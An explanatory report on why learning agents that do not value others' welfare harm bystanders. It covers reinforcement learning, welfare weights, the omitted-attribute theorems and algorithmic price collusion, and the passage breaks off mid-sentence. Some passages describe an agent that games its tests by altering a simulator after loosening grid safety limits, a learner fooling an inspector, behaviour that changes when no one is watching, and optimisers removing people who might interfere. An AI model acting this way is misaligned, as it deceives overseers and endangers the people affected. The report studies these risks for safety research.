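# Harm to other agents by learning systems that lack a model of others' welfare

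## Learning agents and the ways another's welfare can be missing

Learning systems can harm others while doing exactly what their makers trained them to do. Such a system adjusts its behaviour to raise a score, which usually measures one task, such as delivering parcels, collecting dirt or winning games. The people, animals and other programs around it affect the score only if they help or hinder that task, so the system can learn to treat them as aids or obstacles without representing how well or badly they fare. The problem belongs to AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial systems from doing damage their designers did not intend. Research on it also draws on moral philosophy, which examines what counts as a harm and to whom, and on the psychology of empathy.

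In this report, a *learner* is a system that adjusts its behaviour to raise a reward or score, and its *objective* is the quantity its makers train or tell it to maximise. *Welfare* is how well or badly things go for a being, by its own experience or preferences, and a *welfare subject* is any being that can have welfare. A *side effect* is a change the learner causes that its objective neither rewards nor penalises.

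### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. For example, a cleaning robot might work in a small tiled room where a cat is asleep. A *state* specifies where the robot and the cat are and which tiles are dirty at a given moment. An *action* is a move the robot can make. After each action, the room passes into a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the robot receives a *reward*, in this case for reaching dirt. Together, the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards form a Markov decision process.

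The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training consists in improving that rule. To do so the robot has to look past the next reward, which is the job of the *value function*. In the standard notation, which Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, set out clearly, the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k+1}\;\Big|\;s_t=s\Big].$$

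This is the sum of all the rewards the robot can expect from here on, each multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay. The *Q-value* of an action, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the same sum when the first action is $a$ and the policy chooses every action after that. A robot with accurate Q-values for the best policy only has to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

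Suppose that a patch of dirt worth 10 lies two tiles ahead, that the cat is asleep on the tile between, that driving over a cat does not slow the robot down, and that $\gamma$ is 0.9. Going straight ahead takes two steps, so the reward comes one step late and counts for 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going around the cat takes four steps, so the reward counts for 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The robot drives over the cat because that route is worth 1.71 more.

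The cat's position is part of the state, and its habits affect the transition probabilities. If it tends to wake and move off when the motor starts, the Q-values will come to reflect that. But the cat enters the problem on the same terms as a wall or a wet patch of floor. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), counts whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, including a robot's own motors and an animal's own muscles. By this rule, cats and people are part of the environment, as furniture is. The rule doesn't imply anything about whether cats matter, and an agent may know a great deal about its environment. The state could include how much pain the cat is in, but the framework doesn't require it to.

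Treating other agents as part of the environment is awkward when they are learning too. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called the single-agent framework solipsistic because other agents can appear in it only as parts of the environment with fixed behaviour, and he proposed a framework with several adaptive agents instead. A cruder approach is to run a single-agent algorithm in every agent and let each treat the others as part of its environment. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) explains that as the other agents revise their policies, the same action in the same state starts to have different results, and learning slows or fails to settle. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the same point about returns. An agent's expected reward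 can change even if its own behaviour doesn't, because another agent has learnt something.

These objections are about prediction. A learner could model every other agent's policy perfectly and still have no idea whether any of them was suffering. Even a learner that can measure another's welfare may act against it. In Littman's test case, the two players have exactly opposed goals, so a learner's own reward is in effect a perfect measure of how its opponent is doing, and the learner plays to make its opponent do worse.

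### Three robots that run over the cat

The cat's crushed tail does not show what the robot lacked. There are at least three possibilities, and each needs a different repair.

The robot may not represent the cat as an agent. Its network may encode the cat only as a blob of pixels, or a number in a grid, that sometimes occupies the tile ahead, just as it might encode a sock. The robot needs a way to pick out which things in the room perceive, act and can fare well or badly. Toy experiments tend to hide how difficult this is. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, whose test world contains a robot and a cat, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) gave their learner a ready-made mechanism for locating the other agent. They admit that this is an onerous requirement for anything more realistic.

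A better-informed robot predicts the cat's behaviour but still has no *welfare estimate*, a representation of how well off the cat is. It has learnt that the cat bolts when the brush speeds up, and stays away all afternoon after bolting twice. It may even speed up the brush on purpose to clear the rug. Its model represents the bolting but not the fear. More footage of bolting cats will improve its predictions without helping the cat. The robot has to learn to infer the cat's welfare from the cat's posture and cries, and from what the cat seeks and avoids.

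What the robot should infer depends on what welfare is, and philosophers disagree about that. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of account. On experience-based accounts, a being's welfare consists in having good experiences rather than bad ones. On preference-based (or desire-based) accounts, it consists in getting what one wants. A robot could therefore try to improve the cat's experiences, which the paper calls experience-regard, or to satisfy its preferences, which the paper calls preference-regard. The two usually call for the same act, and the paper does not try to separate them in its measurements. They call for different acts when the cat wants to sleep against the robot's hot motor housing, or when it dozes contentedly in a room it would leave if the door were open.

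A learner can also be confident in a wrong estimate of another's welfare. A simple way to make the estimate is to calculate what the learner itself would gain or lose in the other's place. This works tolerably for falls and collisions, but it fails when the two benefit from different things. In an example from Bussmann and colleagues, a robot that earns reward by plugging itself into a wall socket concludes that a cat would like the same.

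A robot can get all of this right and still give the other's welfare no weight. The *welfare weight*, $w$, is how much another's estimated welfare counts in the learner's objective. Suppose the robot correctly estimates that driving over the cat would lower the cat's welfare by 20 units. The straight path is now worth $9-20w$ and the way round is still worth 7.29, so the robot goes round if $w$ exceeds about 0.09. At $w=0$ it would drive straight on however accurate its estimate was, so better perception can't fix the problem and somebody has to change the objective.

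Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues build such weights into their learner, call them "caring coefficients", and describe an agent whose coefficient for others is zero as oblivious to its effect on them. "Oblivious" is slightly misleading, since such an agent may be very well informed. Bussmann and colleagues distinguish more clearly between understanding another's situation ("empathy") and deciding whether and how to act on that understanding ("ethics"). In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), several language models in charge of simulated tractors behave more like the well-informed robot than the oblivious one. They steer round rocks, but name the animal ahead and drive over it anyway.

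### Whether the missing estimate does the harm

Lacking a model of the cat's welfare is neither necessary nor sufficient for the robot to hurt the cat, so it doesn't work as a general explanation of the harm.

A learner can avoid a harm without estimating anyone's welfare. If the robot loses 100 points of reward whenever it hits the cat, the value of the straight path in the example drops from 9 to −91, so the robot goes around. Bussmann and colleagues used a penalty of this size as a baseline, and their learner harmed the cat less. Such a robot only needs to detect the collision, and the penalty would work even if the robot classified the cat as a valuable vase.

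The penalty covers hitting the cat, but not shutting it in a cupboard, tipping over its water bowl or keeping it awake and frightened for a week. A robot that would gain by doing any of these has no reason to hold back. Only the designer has a model of the cat's welfare, and the robot receives just one part of it, the penalty for hitting the cat. A large enough reward can also outweigh that penalty. If the dirt beyond the cat were worth 600 instead of 10, the straight path would score 440 and the detour about 437, so the robot would hit the cat. A designer can raise the penalty but cannot penalize a harm they did not think of.

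A good estimate of another's welfare does not by itself prevent harm. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) isolates this fairly well in an experiment with two simulated animals. Each has an energy level that is either high or low, and high energy drops to low with probability 0.1 at every step. The Possessor controls the food and at each step either eats or passes food to the Partner, which can do nothing. The Possessor's *drive* measures how far its body is from the state it should be in, and is about 0.05 when its energy is high and about 3 when it is low. Its reward is the fall in its drive. Each time it passes food it risks going hungry, so if its reward depends only on its own drive, it does best to eat at every step.

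Yoshida and Man then let the Possessor see the Partner's energy. It carried on much as before, and the Partner went without. In another version they hid the Partner's energy from the Possessor but added half of the Partner's drive to its own:

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}.$$

This Possessor fed the Partner often and rather indiscriminately, giving it more than it needed. When Yoshida and Man combined the two changes, the Possessor passed food more selectively. The weight in the objective still led it to share, but it could now see the Partner's state and pass food when the Partner was low.

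The pattern held in a harder version, in which the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares and infer the Partner's energy from an outward display. Pairs lasted about 350 steps when the Possessor could only read the Partner's state, and about 2,150 when its drive was only coupled to the Partner's. Pairs with both lasted 2,600 to 2,800 steps, though the margins on these figures overlap with the margin for coupling alone. The Possessor learnt how its own display reflected its own energy, then used that to read the Partner's display. This works because Yoshida and Man gave both animals the same way of showing their state, so a robot could not learn to read an animal's purr this way unless it also purred.

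The reward design limits what the experiment can show. In the food-passing game, an episode ends if either animal stays low for ten steps, but a Possessor that eats at every step loses no reward when that happens, because its reward is a change in drive and its drive has stopped changing. If Yoshida and Man had rewarded the Possessor for each step survived, one that could see the Partner starving might have fed it out of self-interest. So the result holds where the other's survival is worth nothing to the learner, which is admittedly the case that matters most.

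Yoshida and Man took their terms from psychology. *Cognitive empathy* is the capacity to understand what another person feels, and *affective empathy* is sharing the feeling. A con artist, for example, needs cognitive empathy but is hindered by affective empathy. *Dark Empaths and Intimate Partner Violence* describes cognitive empathy as value-neutral, meaning that it can be used to help or exploit people. According to a common theory, people with psychopathy, a cluster of traits that includes callousness and manipulativeness, read others normally but feel little for them, which would explain how they charm and deceive.

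The evidence for that theory is mixed. Utanğaç and Lander (2026), in *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, tested 227 adults from the general population. Those with stronger psychopathic traits had lower affective empathy on both a questionnaire and a test. They also rated themselves as worse at understanding others, but psychopathic traits were not associated with scores on a test of identifying emotions in photographs. That fits the theory, although the photograph test was only moderately reliable and could have missed a weak link. Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, pooled 14 studies with 5,328 participants and found a correlation of −0.35 between psychopathy and affective empathy. Machiavellianism, a calculating and deceitful style of dealing with people, correlated at −0.29 with affective empathy and only −0.09 with cognitive empathy.

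Against this, *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses that found deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy, slightly larger for affective empathy. In the literature that *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad* reviews, about nine studies in ten link psychopathy with lower cognitive empathy. Narcissism tends to go with higher cognitive empathy, which researchers suspect narcissists use to manipulate others. Psychopaths who read other people's feelings very well are therefore probably not typical. But the argument about learners requires only that understanding and concern can vary separately, and even the unfavourable studies are compatible with that.

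Comparing AI systems to psychopaths is popular, but misleading if taken too literally. An article from USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, argues that AI agents are sociopathic by nature because they feel nothing. Nerantzi (2025) makes a more careful comparison in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*. She accepts that psychopaths and AI systems both lack moral emotions, but for different reasons. Psychopaths are conscious people with an emotional deficit, whereas nobody has good evidence that current AI systems are sentient. She also adds a motivational component, some readiness to help, to the cognitive and affective components of empathy. The motivational component is the useful one for learning agents. Yoshida and Man's "affective" condition is a coefficient of 0.5 in a formula, and it changed what the Possessor did regardless of whether anything in the simulation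 had feelings.

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) proposes agents that model others' mental states and can therefore infer their well-being. It also warns that an agent could use such a model to manipulate or deceive.

Without a welfare estimate, a learner can be relied on to avoid only the harms that its designer foresaw and penalised, plus any that happen to reduce its reward. With an estimate, it can in principle recognise harms that nobody listed, but it still needs a reason to avoid them. A welfare weight is one such reason. Self-interest is another. For example, a robot might avoid hurting a cat because the owner switches the robot off whenever the cat yowls. Cassel and colleagues reserve the term "welfare regard" for consideration of another for its own sake, and they warn that considerate behaviour does not by itself show this motive. The robot's behaviour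 while the owner was out would reveal its motive, because nobody would be there to switch it off.

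## Why leaving welfare out of the objective leads to harm

The cleaning robot drove over the cat because that route was worth 1.71 points more. Had the cat been asleep under the sofa, the same robot would have done no harm, so one unlucky room doesn't prove much. The general argument that such learners tend to do harm has four premises:

1. The learner's objective leaves out the other's welfare.
2. Something the learner can use for its task also matters to the other.
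3. The learner is able to shift that thing away from the other.
4. No other cost restrains it.

Under these conditions, the more the learner shifts away from the other agent, the higher its score, until nothing remains to shift. Optimisation therefore pushes the other agent's welfare towards its lower limit, regardless of how much the learner knows about that agent.

Suppose an irrigation controller on a farm divides ten units of water between a crop, which gets $x$, and a cattle trough, which gets $y$. To someone who cares about both, a split is worth $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$, so each additional unit given to either one does less good than the one before. The controller's objective is crop growth alone, $\sqrt{x}$.

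| Crop, trough | Controller's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8, 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9.9, 0.1 | 3.15 | 3.46 |
| 10, 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The even split is the best one, but the controller moves away from it until the trough is dry. The most wasteful step is the last, when taking the final tenth of a unit raises its score by about 0.016 and lowers the cattle's welfare by about 0.316, twenty times as much. A small welfare weight would barely help. A controller that maximised $\sqrt{x}+0.1\sqrt{y}$ would leave the cattle about a tenth of a unit.

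### Russell's remark and the vase

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) made this argument in *Of myths and moonshine*, a reply to Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* on the website Edge. When a system optimises over $n$ variables but its objective depends on only $k$ of them, he wrote, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, which is harmful if people care about one of them. He compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which people get what they ask for instead of what they want.

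*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem in machine learning with a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. A penalty for breaking the vase would not cover a shorted socket or a damaged wall. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" to the rest, so the learner may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be bad on average, because the present state of the world partly reflects what people want and disturbing it tends to undo that.

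Side effects can involve objects without welfare, such as a vase, but the problem included other agents from the start. Amodei and colleagues treated avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding harm to other agents' interests, and saw no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add that the same effect may be good for one agent and bad for another. They also cite a later example from Russell, in which a robot sent to buy coffee kills everyone in the shop who stands between it and the coffee.

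The vase and the water trough illustrate slightly different mechanisms. The robot breaks the vase because it is in the way, and the robot gains nothing by looking for more vases. The controller gains from every drop it takes, so a better controller takes more. Russell's remark is mostly about cases like the trough.

### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result close to Russell's remark. In its model, a human cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and the human's utility $U(s)$ in state $s$ is continuous and rises with each attribute. A state is feasible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and also rises with each attribute, so raising one attribute leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value, $b_i$.

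The human can change the world only through a robot, whose score is a continuous, increasing function of fewer than $L$ attributes. The robot moves through feasible states and eventually raises its score to the feasible maximum, or without limit if there is no maximum.

If the state settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If the robot settled in a state where some omitted attribute was still above its floor, it could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed room to raise an attribute that counts toward its score. Its score would go up, so the earlier state could not have been the maximum. This is the farm argument with any number of attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the outcome need not be bad for the human, since gains elsewhere may make up for the loss.

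Their main theorem identifies when it is bad. The condition is that

$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \text{ and } U(s)\ge u\}\ \text{ is compact for every } u.$$

Compact here means closed and bounded. Loosely, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is impossible or worse than $u$. The condition holds if and only if, for every utility level $u$, every incomplete score of this kind and every omitted attribute, there is a floor low enough that the robot eventually drives the human's utility down to $u$ or below.

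The proof that the condition leads to the loss is short:

- Fix a level $u$ and take all the feasible states worth at least $u$ to the human. Because this set is compact, one of its members, $s^*$, has the highest robot score.
- Starting from $s^*$, lower the omitted attribute and use the room to raise one that counts. If the floor is low enough to permit this, the new state is feasible and has a higher score than $s^*$.
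- The new state therefore can't be worth $u$ or more, since $s^*$ had the highest score of all the states that are.
- A robot that drives its score to the top must eventually pass the score of $s^*$ and stay above it. From then on, every state it visits is worth less than $u$.

On the farm, the true value stops falling at 3.16 because the water in a trough cannot drop below zero. Unlimited losses require attributes that can get worse without limit, or at least far enough to outweigh everything else.

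The loss of utility also depends on compactness. Suppose the farm's true value were $x+y$ and both quantities could go below zero. Each unit the controller moved would then add as much to one quantity as it took from the other, so the total would always stay at 10. The human would lose no utility, but the cattle would still lose their water. In the theorem, harm means a loss of utility for the human who gives the robot its objective, so the cattle count only as far as that human cares about them. For a bystander the designer doesn't care about, the relevant result is the simpler one, that the bystander's share falls to its minimum whether or not the designer loses utility.

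Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the sum of the squares of these four cannot exceed 100. Only revenue and engagement quality enter the score, because well-being is very hard to measure. As the system optimises this score, total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. A perfect optimiser would end with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total utility of 14.1, whereas setting all four to five would give 20.

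Two remedies have been proposed. The robot could hold the omitted attributes at their present level, an approach related to impact penalties. Or the human could keep replacing the robot's objective, each time choosing the attributes that currently matter most at the margin. This improves the outcome at every step if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often the human intervenes. If the robot may waste resources, the only instruction that guarantees no loss is to switch off immediately.

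### Objectives that leave nothing out

Neth (2026) objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only objectives that omit some attributes entirely, while a designer could also use a simplified objective that responds to all of them. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report this objection in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* and find conditions under which these simplified objectives can also be catastrophic.

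The simplest model has a finite number of states, each with a human value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the agent's values differ from the human's in at most some fraction of the states. If the human gives no state a value of 1, a catastrophic agent can meet this guarantee whenever the permitted fraction allows even one wrong state. In a railway example, an agent controls two switches, with four possible outcomes. It agrees with the humans about three of them but values a crash at 1, where they value it at 0, so it causes the crash if it has enough power to choose the outcome.

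This result shows that the bad error is possible, but not that it is likely. An agent that valued the crash at 0.1 would also be wrong about one state in four, yet it would still send both trains straight on. An error matters when it puts a bad state at the top of the agent's ranking, because a strong optimiser will then bring about that state, even if its welfare estimates are right everywhere else.

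### Very capable agents

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives a lower bound on how much information a designer must give a very capable agent to make its objective safe. In the paper, an objective is *consequentialist* if it depends only on outcomes and not on how the agent brings them about. The designer fixes the objective in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy that scores best.

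To define a catastrophe they compare two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes is useless but harmless, like a humanoid robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. An agent that understands the world perfectly but pursues an unrelated goal may rearrange everything. The designer's safety threshold, $V^{\dagger}$, lies between the values of these two results. To stay above it, the objective must satisfy

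$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the agent's objective $\hat r$ carries about the designer's true preferences $r^*$. On the right, $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the value the designer gets when the agent pursues the best unrelated goal. The factor $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, here those of two weighted coins. It grows as $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ approaches zero, and in typical cases it is roughly proportional to the information needed to pick out one safe outcome.

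The bound is large mainly because of the factor $1/p$, where $p$ is the largest chance a capable agent has, averaged over the environments it might face, of bringing about any one particular outcome. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to describe enough safe ones that at least one is likely to be available. With made-up values of 0.5 for the threshold and 0.001 for $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$, the $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ factor is only about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes of information about preferences. For a realistic coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes for each outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes.

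One example is an agent that maintains the software of an energy grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The number of outages falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows, and the objective doesn't account for the people who would lose power.

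The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns it is bad to flood one village learns nothing about flooding the next. This looks like the weakest part of the argument, since people can convey "don't flood villages" in very few words. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of similar outcomes that share a value. They argue that the bound stays large if the outcomes in a cluster tend to be possible or impossible together, but they leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

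They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Suppose a penalty keeps the agent close to uninformed behaviour. Then, however few bits the designer can supply, some combination of objective and optimisation strength does better than the best uninformed policy, given a mild condition. The proof shows that a suitable strength exists but doesn't give the designer a way to find it.

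The farm behaves in much the same way. If all ten units of water start in the trough, the true value is 3.16. It rises to 4.47 as the controller diverts the first five units, then falls back to 3.16 as it diverts the rest. If the valve jammed halfway, the harmful objective would produce a useful result. But the cattle lose water throughout, even while the true value is rising.

The definition of catastrophe is still changing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, calls it problematic to measure catastrophe by what an agent with an unrelated goal would do, because that depends on facts about the environment that are not obvious. It instead uses the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. The paper also compares misaligned AI to people clearing a rainforest, who ruin the animals' lives without meaning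 to, but do less harm than people set on torturing them would. The "lower limit" in the omitted-welfare argument needs the same qualification. The controller does serious harm by driving the cattle's water to zero, but it gains nothing by making them suffer in other ways.

### Where the premises fail

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, all attributes compete, because increasing one leaves less room for the others. Much of what matters to others does not compete in this way. For example, the cattle also like shade, which the controller has no use for. It may flood the shaded corner by accident, but it would gain nothing from systematically removing shade, even if it were a better optimiser.

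The learner may also benefit when the other agent does well. If the cattle manure the field, the controller's score might be $\sqrt{x}+0.5\sqrt{y}$, and its best split becomes eight units for the crop and two for the trough. A welfare weight of 0.5 would produce the same split. But this protects the cattle only as long as they are useful. Once a lorry delivers fertiliser, the second term disappears and the controller stops watering them. Even before that, the cattle get the amount that is best for the crop, which may be enough for them to survive but not to be well.

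Weak learners often can't shift much, as the jammed valve shows. A modest goal might seem to work like a weak learner, but *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a reason for doubt. Suppose that an AI has to keep the output $v$ of a widget factory at 15, and that it loses reward according to the square of any deviation. Its expected reward is

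$$\mathbb{E}[-(v-15)^2]=-\mathrm{Var}(v)-(\mathbb{E}[v]-15)^2.$$

The first term rewards the AI for making output abnormally steady, which it might do by building spare capacity, taking over its suppliers or removing people who could interfere. Ordinary good management handles the second term. The algebra is right, but the incentive may be small, because if output already varies very little, the AI gains almost nothing by taking over its suppliers, and a modest drawback would be enough to deter it.

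Uncertainty can also deter a learner from extreme actions. *AGI is likely to be cautious*, a post about artificial general intelligence, objects that the extreme values Russell predicts are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly. The objection is fair for actions that could harm the learner itself. A controller has a reason to hold back if it isn't sure whether draining the trough will burn out its pump. Uncertainty about what will happen to the cattle gives it no such reason, because their fate doesn't affect its score.

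Law and retaliation can also deter harm by penalizing it. Suppose an inspector fines the farm whenever the trough holds less than three units. Leaving three units lowers the controller's score by about 0.52 points, so a certain fine of more than that is enough to change its behavior. If the inspector catches only one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed 5.2 points. A capable learner may also find that it scores higher by fooling the inspector than by watering the cattle. Cattle cannot bring a complaint, so this protection depends on somebody acting for them.

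### From the theorems to trained systems

Both theorems assume successful optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot eventually reaches the highest score the world allows, and the agent in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* knows its environment and picks the best policy for its objective. Real training stops after a limited time. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually then freeze the system's parameters before release, so it no longer explicitly optimises an objective. It may still behave as if it did, and they leave open the question of when frozen systems are safe.

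A trained system can therefore behave better or worse than its reward would suggest. If the irrigation controller never tried closing the trough valve during training, it could go on watering the cattle for years, although its objective gives it no reason to. It may also have learned to close the valve and keep doing so even on days when the crop needs no water. The theorem about omitted attributes also has no timescale, so "eventually" could mean the first day of use or long after the farm has stopped using the controller.

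The catastrophe result does not cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as imitating what people do. Developers often combine such objectives with rewards for outcomes, and neither theorem determines how a system trained on both will treat a bystander. To find out for a particular system, someone has to measure what happens to the bystander as training goes on.

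## How learners come to exploit other agents

A learner can come to exploit other agents by trial and error, without being a perfect optimiser, provided that some of the actions it tries affect another agent in a way that increases the learner's reward. *Exploitation* here means gaining reward through another agent's presence, possessions, reactions or learning, whether or not doing so is wrong. In this sense, a baker who finds out which loaves sell best is exploiting the customers' reactions.

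A learner can increase its reward through another agent in four ways. The agent may be an obstacle that the learner gains by removing. It may hold something the learner can use, such as money or food. It may respond to what the learner does, which lets the learner steer its reactions. It may also adapt over time, which lets the learner steer what the agent learns. One agent can fill several of these roles at once.

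Ordinary reward maximisation can find all of these. Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each action:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward that followed the action, $s'$ is the new state, and the learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest experience counts. The program usually takes the action with the highest entry, but sometimes it picks one at random. If a random action makes another agent move, pay or give way, and reward follows, the update raises the entry for that action and the program picks it more often. The last term passes the gain back to the earlier actions that led up to it.

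A planner runs a similar search, but it tries out actions in a model of its surroundings instead of in the world.

### Obstacles

A cat sleeps in a doorway that a cleaning robot with an arm uses all day. Going round through another room adds two steps to every trip, while picking up the cat and shutting it in a cupboard takes twenty steps, once. If the robot's discount factor is so low that only the next few trips count, it goes round. If future trips count almost fully, it shuts the cat away, because that takes fewer steps in total from the eleventh trip onwards. A far-sighted learner has more reason to remove an obstacle than a short-sighted one, because removal takes extra steps now to save steps later.

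A basic Q-learner would probably never learn to shut the cat in the cupboard. It would have to grip the cat, carry it to the cupboard and close the door, in that order and by chance, before its table recorded any benefit. A planner could find this sequence at once if its model included the fact that the cat fits in the cupboard. Neither program needs to represent the cat as an agent to find it.

### Buyers who hold money

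A shop's pricing program takes buyers into account because they have money to spend. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market in which two Q-learning programs sell competing products. In each period, both programs choose one of 15 prices, and each earns its margin multiplied by its sales. A program's state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 225 states, and its table has 3,375 entries, one for each combination of state and price. The discount factor is 0.95. Both programs start by choosing prices at random and do so less often over time. They cannot communicate, and they begin with no knowledge of the market.

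Two prices serve as reference points. At the competitive price, neither program could earn more in a single period by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price maximises their joint profit. With a unit cost of 1, these come to about 1.47 and 1.93. Calvano and colleagues measured where the programs ended up between them by the profit gain

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^{N}}{\pi^{M}-\pi^{N}},$$

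where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm after learning, $\pi^N$ the profit at the competitive price and $\pi^M$ the profit at the monopoly price. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates, with 1,000 sessions for each. The profit gain ranged from 70 to 90 per cent, and it was 85 per cent in the combination they studied most closely.

The programs kept prices up by punishing price cuts. To show this, Calvano and colleagues took trained pairs and forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. In a typical pair, both had been charging 1.78. The other program cut its own price by about 13 per cent in the next period, to roughly 1.54, and then both prices climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the discounted profits of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent on average.

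Trial and error could produce this pattern as follows. A program that keeps its price high after a rival undercuts it sells little, so its entries for lower prices in that state rise. It then starts to respond with lower prices, and the resulting price war reduces the rival's entry for the original cut. Once cutting has a lower entry than holding, both programs keep their prices high. Calvano and colleagues do not claim to have traced this process in detail, and they list the dynamics of learning among the things that still need explaining.

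Their demand formula also implies a loss for buyers. About 94 per cent of potential customers buy one of the two products at the competitive price, and about 83 per cent do at a price of 1.78. Under the standard formula for this kind of demand, consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, falls from 0.715 to 0.440 per potential customer. The firms' joint profit rises from 0.446 to 0.646. Buyers therefore lose 0.275 and the firms gain 0.200, a net loss of 0.075.

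The programs don't represent this loss. They represent the rival only by its price in the previous period, which Q-learning treats like any other state variable. Buyers aren't part of the state and affect a program only through its profit. A learner can therefore exploit people without representing their welfare, their behaviour or even their existence.

High prices alone wouldn't prove that the programs had learnt to collude. In some earlier simulations, even programs with no memory charged high prices. Such programs cannot punish anyone, which suggested they had failed to learn the best policy. Calvano and colleagues tested for this by lowering the discount factor to 0.35, so that future punishment hardly counted. The profit gain fell to 16 per cent, and about 12 of those 16 points could come from the coarse price menu alone. Their programs without memory also priced nearly competitively.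 In the main setting, both programs played an exact best response to each other in about half the sessions, and on average they gave up only 0.2 per cent of the available profit.

A more practical objection is that training takes too long. With mid-range settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take eight years if prices changed every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues answer that prices start to rise long before learning ends, and that firms could train their programs in simulation before using them. The second answer is only partly convincing, because the programs learnt to coordinate with a particular partner. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 per cent to about 20. It then recovered to slightly below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

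The market is also very simple. Adding competitors reduced the profit gain, to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four, but did not remove it. The gain was 76 per cent when one firm's costs were half the other's, and between 70 and 80 per cent when demand varied at random. The largest drop, to below 60 per cent, came when a competitor entered and left at random. But the researchers made these changes one at a time, and they left open how programs of different designs would behave towards each other. Their experiment shows that simple learners can arrive at collusion unaided, but it does not estimate how often they do so in real shops.

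### Drivers who will brake

Autonomous cars traditionally treated a human-driven vehicle as a moving obstacle, predicting its path and keeping out of its way. This was safe but overly cautious. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) had their car account for how human drivers would react to it. They approximated the driver as a reward maximiser, like the car, and estimated the driver's reward by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from observed behaviour.

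The car then solves one optimisation inside another. Let $u_R$ be the car's planned movements, $u_H$ the driver's, and $x_0$ the present positions and speeds. The car chooses

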